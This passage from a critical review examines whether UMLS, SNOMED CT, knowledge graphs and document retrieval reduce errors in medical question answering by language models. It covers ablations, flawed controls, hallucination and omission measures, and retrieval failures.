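|---|---|---|
| First release of 2020 | 57.7 | 10.0 |
| First release of 2021 | 71.8 | 12.5 |
| First release of 2023 | 67.5 | 12.1 |
| First release of 2023, DrugBank and Disease Database only | 1.0 | 0.8 |

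Moving from the 2020 release to any later one changed the set of linked concepts for at least 99.4 percent of the questions. Restricting the source vocabularies had a much larger effect. QA-GNN and GreaseLM use only the two vocabularies in the last row, which leave about one concept per question.

Linking fails most often on the answer options, because they are short and give the linker little context. In QA-GNN's data for the MedQA test, 3.3 percent of the questions had no linked concept, compared with 58.8 percent of the answer options. DRAGON uses the same linker with more vocabularies, and 24.5 percent of its answer options had no linked concept. With MetaMap, about 1 percent had none. The choice of linker and the choice of vocabularies therefore both affect how many options go unlinked.

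QA-GNN is meant to reason along paths from the question to each answer, but for most options it had no concept where a path could end. Finding concepts in only some of the options can also distort the comparison, because the model may then receive evidence for those options and none for the others. When Zeng and colleagues ran scispaCy for their own tests, it found a concept in the correct answer for 86 percent of MedQA questions, but in all four options for only 65 percent.

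### Serine and ethanol as placeholders

When the linker finds nothing, the software still has to pass something on, and Zeng and colleagues found in the published code that several systems insert a fixed concept. They use serine, an amino acid, if the question has no linked concept, and ethanol (alcohol) if the answer has none. None of the reviewed papers mentions this. A researcher examining the graph for a heart attack question could find alcohol in it and mistake it for medical evidence.

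The placeholders probably did little harm to QA-GNN's scores. QA-GNN answered 37.4 percent of MedQA questions correctly with them, 38.0 percent with a random concept instead and 37.9 percent with no retrieval for the affected items. These differences are within the variation between training runs.

Irrelevant facts may do more harm when they go into a prompt. In Canedo's experiment, the models scored 23 percent with unrelated facts and 30 percent with no facts. The effect varied by model, and two of the six showed none. When the prompt also included an instruction to use only the supplied facts, F1 with unrelated facts fell below 1 percent. Such an instruction could be useful in a hospital if it led the model to report that it lacked evidence, but the software would still need to tell the clinician that linking had failed.

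*ReGraM* (2026) describes a different fallback for when its search finds too little in the graph. A language model writes hypothetical triples, using only a permitted list of concepts and relations, and a reviewing step checks them. This keeps the triples relevant, but they come from the model's memory, so they should not count as independent support from the terminology.

### Retraining two systems with an almost empty graph

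The most direct test of UMLS's contribution is an ablation by Zeng and colleagues, who retrained QA-GNN and GreaseLM on MedQA with seven different graphs. Four graphs used all the vocabularies in different UMLS releases, two used restricted sets, and the last was almost empty, with only the serine and ethanol placeholders. They kept the rest of each system the same, trained every version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

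| System | Accuracy with the six real graphs | Accuracy with the almost empty graph |
|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN | 37.5–38.7% | 37.4% |
| GreaseLM | 37.7–39.3% | 36.7% |

For QA-GNN, the real graphs made no clear difference. The gain originally reported for it over the same language model without a graph was 0.8 percentage points. This is smaller than the gap between the best and worst real graphs here, so it is not good evidence that medical relations helped. The gain could come from chance or from the additional network's trainable parameters.

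GreaseLM did worse with the almost empty graph than with any of the real ones, so it may have used some of their content. The evidence is weak, though. The smallest gap was 1 percentage point, or about 13 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test, and accuracy with the 2020 release had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over the three training runs.

These results undermine the credit given to UMLS in this line of research, but they don't show that its relations are useless. The relevant relations may never have reached the model, because the linker missed the answer or pruning removed the path. The systems may also have been too weak to use them. They scored below 40 percent on four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent and current models score above 90 percent.

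UMLS content does measurably affect performance in at least one other use. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that deleting a random fifth of the concepts or adding false relations lowered the performance of *FAITH*, a system that checks medical answers against UMLS.

### Tests with current models

Zeng and colleagues also tested ten newer open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. They put UMLS content in the prompt in three forms: the relations around the linked concepts, only the paths from question to answer, and those paths with definitions and semantic types added.

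No form was best on every dataset. Most models did best with paths that included definitions and semantic types on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On PubMedQA, nine of the ten models did best with the plain relations. In a separate test on MedQA with Qwen3.5 models, longer paths of up to four steps helped more than shorter ones.

All these gains were measured only on questions that the model had answered wrongly without UMLS, so the results omit correct answers that became wrong once the model received the UMLS content. For example, a model might answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on its own. If the added relations correct 25 of its 100 errors but spoil 30 of its correct answers, overall accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 percent, although the published recovery rate of 25 percent would look like a substantial gain.

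The models would correct some wrong answers even if the relations had no medical value. A model that abandons a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. The models in this test also generated their answers with some randomness, so simply asking again would have corrected some errors. A fair comparison would measure how many wrong answers the models correct when the prompt contains irrelevant relations, or none.

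The results for individual models can also rest on very few questions. In a small trial where the models wrote out their reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B corrected 54.5 percent of its errors when given question-to-answer paths, but only 9.1 percent when given the surrounding relations. These percentages match six and one out of 11, so the sample may have been only 11 questions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery rates cannot show which form of evidence most improves overall accuracy.

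In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) measured accuracy on all questions, including those the model could already answer. They used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, rather than UMLS. GPT-5.2 answered 92.7 percent of a sample of MedQA questions correctly without the graph, 91.3 percent with triples from a simple search, and 92.0 percent when another model wrote queries to the graph. Three weaker models also showed no clear gain. The samples had at most 200 questions, so the test could have missed a small benefit or harm.

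The same method raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 21 to 100 percent on facts that no model could have learned. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru invented drugs and diseases, put the relations between them into a graph and asked multiple-choice questions about them. These questions were much easier than real clinical ones, because each answer was in the graph and the model only had to look it up. The researchers' company makes the graph database they used, although that gave them no obvious reason to publish the poor results on MedQA.

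Their explanation is that a graph helps only if it contains information the model didn't learn in training and can't infer. Most basic relations in SNOMED CT, such as the one between a heart attack and dead heart muscle, appear in many medical texts. A hospital may gain more from a graph of information that isn't in the training data, such as its own treatment protocols or recent changes to its list of approved drugs.

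## Experiments that test whether terminology content reduces errors

When a model answers more accurately after receiving SNOMED CT content, the improvement may have come from the software also giving it a second attempt, clearer instructions or an easier version of the question. Zeng and colleagues separated the effect of the content from these other causes in two older systems by retraining them with an almost empty graph. The systems lost little or no accuracy. Studies of newer models rarely include such a strict control.

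### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same model with and without the terminology content, on the same questions and with the same number of attempts. Suppose a model reads the invented emergency note, about a patient on warfarin with a suspected heart attack, and writes an assessment that leaves out the warfarin. The software then supplies the SNOMED CT entry for myocardial infarction and asks again, and the new assessment mentions the warfarin. The entry contains nothing about warfarin, so the improvement probably came from the second attempt. To check this, researchers would have to repeat the question without the entry, or with an unrelated one.

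The test also needs enough questions. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru began their knowledge graph study with an eight-question pilot, in which the graph seemed to raise the weakest model's accuracy by 25 percentage points (two answers) and lower the strongest model's by 12.5 (one answer). The pattern disappeared when they used 200 questions.

Clinicians should judge the errors, because automatic scoring can be badly wrong. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital records, compared keyword scoring with a physician's judgment of 240 answers. The two agreed on only 54 percent. Keyword scoring was usually too strict, often because the reference answer was wrong. But on questions about what had changed between hospital stays, it passed every answer from one system, while the physician judged none of them fully correct. The answers passed because they named the right drugs, but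 they got the comparison wrong.

### SNOMED CT definitions for "unknown" answers

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested a system that consults SNOMED CT only when the model is unsure. They used 1,000 questions from MedQA, the US licensing exam collection, and 1,000 from MedReason, which pairs medical questions with worked reasoning. The system has four steps:

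1. The model sees the question with all its options and writes out its reasoning without choosing an answer.
2. It judges each option separately against that reasoning, as true, false or unknown.
3. For each "unknown", software fetches SNOMED CT definitions and synonyms from BioPortal, an online library of medical vocabularies.
4. The model judges all the options for that question again, using its earlier reasoning and the SNOMED CT content.

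The table shows the percentage of options that the models judged correctly. An "unknown" counts as an error.

| Questions and model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning (step 2) | After the SNOMED CT stage (step 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, GPT-5.5 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| MedReason, DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 91.1 | 93.4 |
| MedQA, GPT-5.5 | 95.1 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9 | 94.2 | 96.0 |

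These figures look better than ordinary exam scores because a program that called every option false would score 75 percent. GPT-5.5's accuracy on MedReason, counted by whole question, rose from 82.9 to 92.5 percent in the SNOMED CT stage. The gains from that stage were smaller on MedQA, where the models had fewer errors left to correct. Writing out the reasoning, which required no terminology, helped at least as much as the SNOMED CT stage in every row.

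To control for the second attempt, Ranjan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the options for 100 MedReason questions again without any SNOMED CT content. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, or one option in 400. They conclude that the terminology produced most of the 4.2-point gain on the full set.

The control is weaker than it looks because the second attempt had little opportunity to change the score. It repeated only the questions that had an "unknown" option. GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" 95 times in the full set, so a typical 100 questions would include at most about ten that qualified.

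The published counts also don't fit the procedure described. DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" for only 14 MedReason options. These belong to at most 14 questions, which have about 56 options in total, but the reported gain of 2.3 points equals about 92 options. The final stage must therefore have changed answers to questions for which the model had never answered "unknown". GPT-5.5's results have a similar problem, since the gain equals about 96 questions but at most 95 contained an "unknown".

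The extra gain may have come from the format of the final-stage prompt, which lists all the options together, with instructions to compare them and a note that exactly one is correct. In step 2, the model judged each option alone, so it could label two of them true, or none. The new format makes the task easier with or without SNOMED CT. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the final stage as judging each option in isolation, which contradicts the prompt.) A fair control would use the same prompt on all the same questions, with the definitions removed or replaced by irrelevant ones.

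Even the corrected "unknown" answers are weak evidence that the terminology helped. In the final stage, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 64 of the 95 options it had marked "unknown". Three-quarters of all options are false, so changing every "unknown" to "false" would have corrected about 71 if those options were typical. In one case, the search for "left lateral", a position for an abdominal X-ray, returned the dental term "Lateral openbite – left". GPT-5.5 dismissed the entry as a mistake and still answered correctly. Most retrieved entries were at least plausible, but when a plausible entry preceded a correct answer, GPT-5.5 referred to it in only 14 of 59 explanations.

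On MedQA, GPT-5.5's "unknown" answers fell from about 56 to 4 in the final stage, but its definite wrong answers rose from about 48 to 60. An exam score treats both as errors, but the difference matters in clinical use because a doctor who reads "unknown" at least knows to look elsewhere. The models also seldom answered "unknown" in cases they got wrong. In step 2 on MedReason, GPT-5.5 gave about 225 definite wrong answers and DeepSeek-R1 about 340. A system that consults SNOMED CT only after an "unknown" would not correct those errors.

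Ranjan and colleagues found that most of the errors remaining after the final stage were on questions that depended on a missing image or asked about treatment. The treatment errors are unsurprising, since SNOMED CT contains no treatment advice.

Each result in the study also comes from a single run, so the published margins of error leave out variation between runs. All the questions were multiple choice, whereas a doctor with a real patient has no list of four diagnoses that is certain to include the right one.

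### Summaries steered by SNOMED CT

Terminology content can also influence a model while it is writing. Mehenni and Zouaq (2024), in *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, used SNOMED CT this way to summarize intensive care notes. Their software finds the SNOMED CT concepts in a note and has the model write a short sentence about each one. The model keeps ten partly written versions of the sentence in progress, a technique called beam search. After every ten tokens, a program scores the versions and favors those that

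- mention concepts beneath the chosen one in the SNOMED CT hierarchy
- mention concepts that help define it, such as body temperature for fever
- repeat pairs of words from the note.

The software then keeps the concepts most relevant to a specialty, and the model turns the sentences about them into a summary.

To measure hallucination, Mehenni and Zouaq compared the concepts in each summary with those in the notes:

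hallucination score = concepts in the summary but not in the notes ÷ all concepts in the summary

On 400 hospital admissions, the small model Phi-3 scored 45.7 percent with an ordinary prompt and 38.0 percent with the full method. Zephyr, which is about twice the size, dropped less, from 45.4 to 43.8 percent. The two methods did not have the same number of attempts, because the ordinary prompt produced a summary in one pass and the full method made a separate pass for every concept.

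In a better-matched comparison, a second language model estimated how well the notes supported each individual sentence. Phi-3 averaged 0.83 with ordinary writing, 0.85 with beam search that did not use SNOMED CT, and 0.90 with the full scoring. Zephyr averaged 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. Part of the improvement came from considering several versions of each sentence. Mehenni and Zouaq did not test the three scoring rules separately, so the rest may have come from the rule that rewards copying the note's wording.

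The hallucination score also misses some dangerous mistakes. It would not rise if a summary turned "r/o MI" into a confirmed heart attack, because the summary would contain no concept that was absent from the note. Leaving out warfarin would not raise it either. No clinician reviewed the summaries, and Mehenni and Zouaq acknowledge that their automatic scores may be unreliable.

### Small models and large models

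Phi-3 gained more than Zephyr, which fits other findings that outside content can help a model more when it has less built-in knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI* (2025) tested this on eight models with up to 70 billion parameters, using a graph of 43,200 cause-and-effect relations. Software had extracted the relations from 5,000 research abstracts on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina.

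Adding a graph of relations improved SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 78.2 to 95.6 percent on true/false questions that needed a single relation. Mistral-7B improved from 45 to 76 percent on multiple-choice questions that needed several. The 70-billion-parameter models barely changed, but they scored 97 to 98 percent without the graph and could gain at most 3 points. The experiment doesn't show whether large models would benefit on harder questions, and it isn't direct evidence about SNOMED CT because the relations came from research papers.

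Not every medical graph helps a weak model. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's study, GPT-4.1 nano answered only 71.3 percent of MedQA questions correctly on its own, so it had room to improve, but adding the graph made no clear difference. The retrieved relations were probably not the ones needed to answer the questions.

Even giving models new facts may help less than expected. The same researchers asked models to match 13 drugs approved in the United States in 2026 with the conditions they treat. Without the graph, the models were right about 84 percent of the time, although most of them predated the approvals. Drug names follow conventions that reveal the answer, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer whose name has no such clue. The models matched it correctly in only one of 12 attempts without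 the graph, but answered correctly with it.

The graph format seems to matter little when the needed fact is simple. In another experiment, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru invented 40 facts and wrote them up as ordinary text. The model scored 20 percent without the text, 100 percent with it, and also 100 percent when software first put the facts into a graph. A hospital that wants a model to know its treatment protocols may therefore get the same benefit from supplying the document.

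### Comparisons scored by clinicians

In several recent studies, clinicians rated the systems' answers. Most of these systems drew their facts from guidelines, research or drug labels, and used terminologies only to organize those facts, if they used them at all.

One design uses an ontology, a formal scheme that fixes which kinds of concept and relation a knowledge graph may contain. *Ontology-grounded knowledge graphs for mitigating hallucinations in large language models* (Taha, Morsey and Ali, 2026) applies this design to clinical question answering. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, a Chinese team (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians evaluate a system of this type. The team built its graph from 142 publications on ready-made traditional remedies for children with flu, and used ICD-11 and Chinese national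 standards to help standardize the names.

DeepSeek-Flash answered 80 questions, once with the graph and once without it. Three specialists rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. In the 78 pairs on which they could reach a verdict, they found unsupported statements in 11 of the answers produced without the graph and in none of those produced with it. Average accuracy rose from 2.0 without the graph to 3.1 with it on a scale from 0 to 5, so answers free of unsupported statements could still be far from fully correct.

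This design is much fairer than most, but the questions favored the graph. Li and colleagues wrote them from the same publications that they had put into the graph, and 20 of the 80 were about where a piece of evidence came from. The version with the graph was also instructed to use only the retrieved facts and to report when they were insufficient, which may by itself have prevented some unsupported statements. Such statements could also still occur despite the count of zero. If 2 percent of such answers contained an unsupported statement, a sample of 78 would still include none about one time in five.

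Omissions are harder to measure, because someone has to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) did this for a graph based on clinical guidelines. An automatic check on 60 questions looked for required information that the answers left out:

| Model | Omission rate without retrieval | Omission rate with the guideline graph |
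|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 6.7% |

In a separate blinded evaluation, two clinicians rated the answers 4.21 on average without retrieval and 4.68 with the full system. Their agreement with the automatic check makes the result more convincing. Again, though, the missing information came from guidelines rather than a terminology.

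A graph can also help a strong model when the task calls for specialized facts. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 access to a hospital's research database, with or without SPOKE, a large graph of genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. A physician and a bioinformatician scored the results of 100 research tasks from 0 to 2. Access to SPOKE raised each model's average by about 0.2 points, but both averages stayed below 1.3. Some tasks combined patient data with the kind of biological information SPOKE contains, so an improvement was likely. The tasks involved research work, such as counting groups of patients, rather than decisions about one patient.

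*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (2026) compared three systems that answer questions from patients recovering from surgery. One retrieved documents, one used only a knowledge graph, and one used both. Three clinical experts rated 750 answers without knowing which system had produced them. The graph-only system did far worse than the other two. Adding the graph to the documents raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, a difference of five questions that could be due to chance.

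The largest reduction in errors came from giving the model a source that directly covered the decision. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), a model checked the same 213 prescriptions with and without the drugs' package inserts, the official leaflets on dosing and interactions. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42 of the model's reviews without the inserts and in 10 with them. The 42 consisted of 19 cases of wrong dosing advice, 16 invented drug interactions and 7 false indications (conditions the drug isn't meant to treat).

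The inserts also rarely introduced new hallucinations. In 33 prescriptions, the model hallucinated without the inserts but not with them, while the reverse happened in one. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Checking a new prescription for someone on warfarin would involve the same kind of question.

### What reviews of the research found

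Older studies are no more conclusive about SNOMED CT itself. Of the 19 studies in Chang and Sung's 2024 review that compared performance with and without it, 17 reported an improvement. The gains ranged from 0.87 to 131.66 percent, but they can't be averaged because they are relative changes on different tasks. The largest came from translating medical text from Basque into Spanish, where a standard translation score rose from 10.55 to 24.44. That result shows that SNOMED CT can supply medical vocabulary to a system that lacks it, but not that it reduces clinical errors in a current model.

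Selective reporting may have made the results look better than they were. Excluding those that used the standard translation score, seven studies gave only one performance measure, and most did not test whether their gains could be due to chance. In one study that reported more measures, SNOMED CT helped a system find more of the medical terms in a text, but a larger share of the terms it returned were wrong, so F1 hardly changed. The review's tables also list two results as gains even though the scores fall, so either the sign or the order of the figures is wrong. Chang and Sung concluded that reporting was too inconsistent to say definitively whether SNOMED CT helps.

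Reporting was still inadequate in 2026. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of health care systems that give a language model retrieved documents or graph content. People evaluated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the evaluators agreed. Forty-five studies included a formal safety evaluation. In 140 studies (89 percent), all testing took place outside clinical work. Of the 27 studies that used graphs, only six checked whether the graph had been built correctly, so in most of the others an error in the graph could pass unnoticed into the answers.

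### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues | Two models before and after a SNOMED CT stage; exam questions; small control | Accuracy per option up 1.1 to 4.2 points | The whole final stage improves exam scores; SNOMED CT's share is unknown |
| Mehenni and Zouaq | Two small models with and without SNOMED CT steering; automatic scoring | Support for sentences up 0.03 to 0.05 over plain beam search | The combined scoring rules may help small models stay closer to the notes |
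| *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI* | Eight models with and without a graph from research abstracts | Large gains for small models, little change at 70 billion parameters | A graph can make up for knowledge that a small model lacks |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | Four models with and without a public medical graph | No clear change on MedQA; large gains on invented facts | Retrieval helps when it supplies a needed fact that the model can't recall or infer |
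| Li and colleagues | One model with and without a graph; 80 questions; three blinded specialists | Answers with unsupported statements fell from 11 to 0 of 78 | Curated evidence reduces unsupported statements on questions it covers |
| *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* | Three models with and without a guideline graph; two blinded clinicians in a separate evaluation | Omission rates fell from 17–28% to 7–10% | Guideline content reduces omissions |
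| Bellucci and colleagues | Two models with patient data, with and without a biological graph; two expert raters | Average score up about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 | A specialized graph helps with research tasks |
| *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* | Documents, a graph, or both; three blinded experts | Graph alone far worse; adding it to documents gave 2 points | Documents matter more; the graph's added value is uncertain |
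| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* | One system with and without package inserts; 213 prescriptions | Reviews with hallucinations fell from 42 to 10 | Drug information reduces errors in checking prescriptions |

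## Retrieving medical documents and using them as evidence

Guidelines and package inserts reduced errors in these comparisons because they contained facts the decisions depended on. A terminology contains few such facts. For the patient in the invented emergency note, the doctor needs to know whether a second anticlotting drug is safe with warfarin, at what dose, and which blood test to run first. The answers come from clinical trials and the committees that turn trial results into guidelines. The answers also vary with conditions such as the patient's age and kidney function, which don't fit into a triple of two concepts and a relation.

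Developers can add treatment knowledge to a graph by hand, but they have to do it disease by disease. Saidu and Wall (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support*, built a graph for pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare disorder in which the body resists a hormone that regulates calcium. They took diagnostic criteria and treatments from papers, textbooks and guidelines. The graph had 160 concepts and 252 relations, and covered only that disorder and some features of epilepsy, which doctors can confuse it with. They instructed the model to answer only from the graph, so it had no information to use for malaria, which they included as a control. Searching the documents directly avoids most of the work of building a graph and covers far more of medicine.

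### How a search supplies the evidence

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software forms a query, ranks the passages by how well they match it and puts the highest-ranked ones in the model's prompt. The model then selects which passages to rely on and writes the answer, usually with citations.

Software can expand a query about "MI" with synonyms from UMLS and the subject heading for articles on heart attacks (D009203). But if it wrongly links "MI" to mitral insufficiency, the whole search will be misdirected and the model will receive passages about leaking heart valves.

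The query can also include the rest of the patient's record. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) outlines a prescribing tool that codes diagnoses in ICD-10, laboratory results in LOINC and drugs in RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names. The tool combines these codes with the doctor's notes in a single embedding. Warfarin would then be part of the search, but it might barely affect the ranking because it is one item among many. The paper reports only a preliminary evaluation.

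There are two common ways to rank passages. Keyword methods such as BM25 favor passages that share words with the query. Embedding methods can also match passages that use different words. One of these is MedCPT, whose developers trained it on searches in PubMed, the US index of medical research. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, describe a way to combine the two rankings:

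score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in the second list)

A passage that comes 1st in one list and 10th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. A passage that comes 3rd in both scores 2/63, or 0.0317, and ranks higher. The score reflects how closely a passage resembles the question, so a high-scoring passage may not contain the answer.

### An expert evaluation of each step

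*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised) is the most detailed study of where this process fails. It used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered all 200 with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. The search covered 23.9 million PubMed articles as well as guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. MedCPT ranked the passages, and the models received the top 16.

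The researchers judged both passages and answers against *must-have statements*, single facts that an adequate answer has to include. For a question about the patient on warfarin, one might be that the doctor should measure how strongly the warfarin is acting before giving another anticlotting drug. The 200 questions had 1,924 statements, or nearly ten each. Clinicians had already marked the statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations, and a medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81 percent of its choices.

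Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students compared every passage with every must-have statement for its question (30,784 judgments) and matched the references in the answers to the retrieved passages (26,032). Nine doctors in specialist training judged whether the statements in the answers were factual (15,970) and whether the answers included the must-have statements (7,696). The doctors did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval.

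The search often failed to find the needed evidence. Only 21.8 percent of the passages supported even one must-have statement, fully or in part, and for 31 percent of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 40.7 percent of the must-have statements, with 53.6 percent for patient questions and 27.8 percent for exam questions. Coverage may be lower for exam questions because each describes a whole case, and the fact that separates two possible diagnoses may not resemble that description.

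The models also made poor use of what the search found. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages they cited were relevant (41 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B). Each question had about 3.5 relevant passages, of which GPT-4o cited 49 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 27 percent. No retrieved passage matched 11 percent of GPT-4o's references or about 35 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The researchers looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13 percent of GPT-4o's and 77 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's.

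With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no false statement fell from 68 to 62 percent for GPT-4o and from 39.5 to 38.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The factuality of individual statements fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The measure for whole answers is stricter because one false statement fails an answer, and answers contained about 20 statements on average. If each of 20 statements had an independent 98 percent chance of being true, only 67 percent of answers would be free of errors.

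The exact size of GPT-4o's 6-point drop is uncertain, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and the doctors agreed only moderately on which statements were factual. The results showed no sign of the improvement expected from retrieval.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the answers included each must-have statement. The table shows how much of this content they included without and with retrieval, grouped by whether the search found a supporting passage and whether the model cited it.

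| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Part of the contrast between the first two rows is automatic, since a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage supporting it. The last row doesn't have this problem because the search came before the model wrote anything. When the passages lacked a fact, Llama-3.1-8B often omitted it, even if it had included that fact when answering from memory. Similarly, a model that would have mentioned warfarin's bleeding risk on its own might omit it after receiving 16 passages about heart attacks in general.

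Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also more often false. When Llama-3.1-8B cited a relevant passage, 94 percent of its statements were factual, compared with 85 percent when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97 and 95 percent. In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and had not examined safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy was contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

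Much of this doesn't show up in exam scores, which measure only the final choice. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 308 exam questions, from which the sample came, was 71.1 percent without retrieval and 70.5 percent with it.

### Whether the search or the model is at fault

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models' weak use of evidence is the main limit on the benefit of retrieval. They tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four ranking methods and four document collections. On questions that required a written answer, the best collection raised any model's average score by at most 1.2 points. The choice of collection also made little difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 14.1 with medical textbooks and 14.2 with Yahoo Answers, a website where members of the public answered each other's questions.

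The experiment doesn't establish this. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so it can miss a wrong dose. Nobody judged whether the retrieved passages were relevant. If all four ranking methods found as little useful material as the search in Kim and colleagues' study, changing the method would make no difference, however well the models used evidence. This explanation fits the clearest gain, where searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.7 to 27.4 on questions that experts had based on PubMed articles.

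A better test is to improve the search and see whether the answers improve too. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small model on the user's device. On the developers' search test, a better embedding model and programs that reorder the results raised the share of relevant passages among the top three from 49 percent to between 72 and 79 percent. The answers did not include more of the key facts. The result was the same after a new prompt cut the share of questions the model deflected from a third to 3 percent.

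This partly supports Nourbakhsh and colleagues, but a higher share of relevant passages doesn't mean that the passages contain more of the necessary facts, since three relevant passages can all repeat the same point.

### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tested one fix for each of the two weak steps. To improve the search, the model first answered the question without any retrieved documents, and the software used that draft answer as the query. A draft about a patient on warfarin would probably mention bleeding and blood tests, so the search could find passages on them even if the doctor's question didn't mention them.

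The researchers trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. It examined the top 256 passages and passed on at most 32. If it rejected all of them, the model answered without any. The filter's F1 against the experts was only 62 percent, but GPT-4o scored 44 percent on the same task without special training. That lower score helps explain why GPT-4o relied on so many irrelevant passages.

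The table gives the accuracy of nine models without retrieval, with ordinary retrieval and with both repairs. The exam column covers 2,374 questions from five collections. The 1,278 clinical cases were published in the JAMA medical journals, and for each one the model chose a diagnosis or next step from four options.

| Model | Exam questions: none / ordinary / repaired | Clinical cases: none / ordinary / repaired |
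|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 / 56.0 / 60.5% | 55.1 / 54.8 / 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 / 66.7 / 68.6% | 65.5 / 64.8 / 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 / 69.9 / 73.3% | Not tested |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 / 70.3 / 72.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 / 70.7 / 73.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 / 75.8 / 76.2% | 73.2 / 71.0 / 75.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 / 75.6 / 77.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 / 76.2 / 77.2% | Not tested |
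| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 / 79.9 / 81.5% | 85.4 / 80.4 / 84.4% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the exam scores of six of the nine models. Repaired retrieval scored higher than ordinary retrieval every time, but the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, did best with no retrieval. On the clinical cases, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 5.0 points. The repairs reduced that loss to one point, which could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the model fewer passages, or none, rather than better ones.

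The filter and query rewriting each helped Llama-3.1-8B on the exam questions. Accuracy was 57.8 percent with the filter alone, 58.7 percent with query rewriting alone and 60.5 percent with both. Accuracy on the clinical cases fell when the software searched only Wikipedia, but it also fell when the software searched only textbooks, reference articles and guidelines, so restricting a search to authoritative sources doesn't necessarily improve it.

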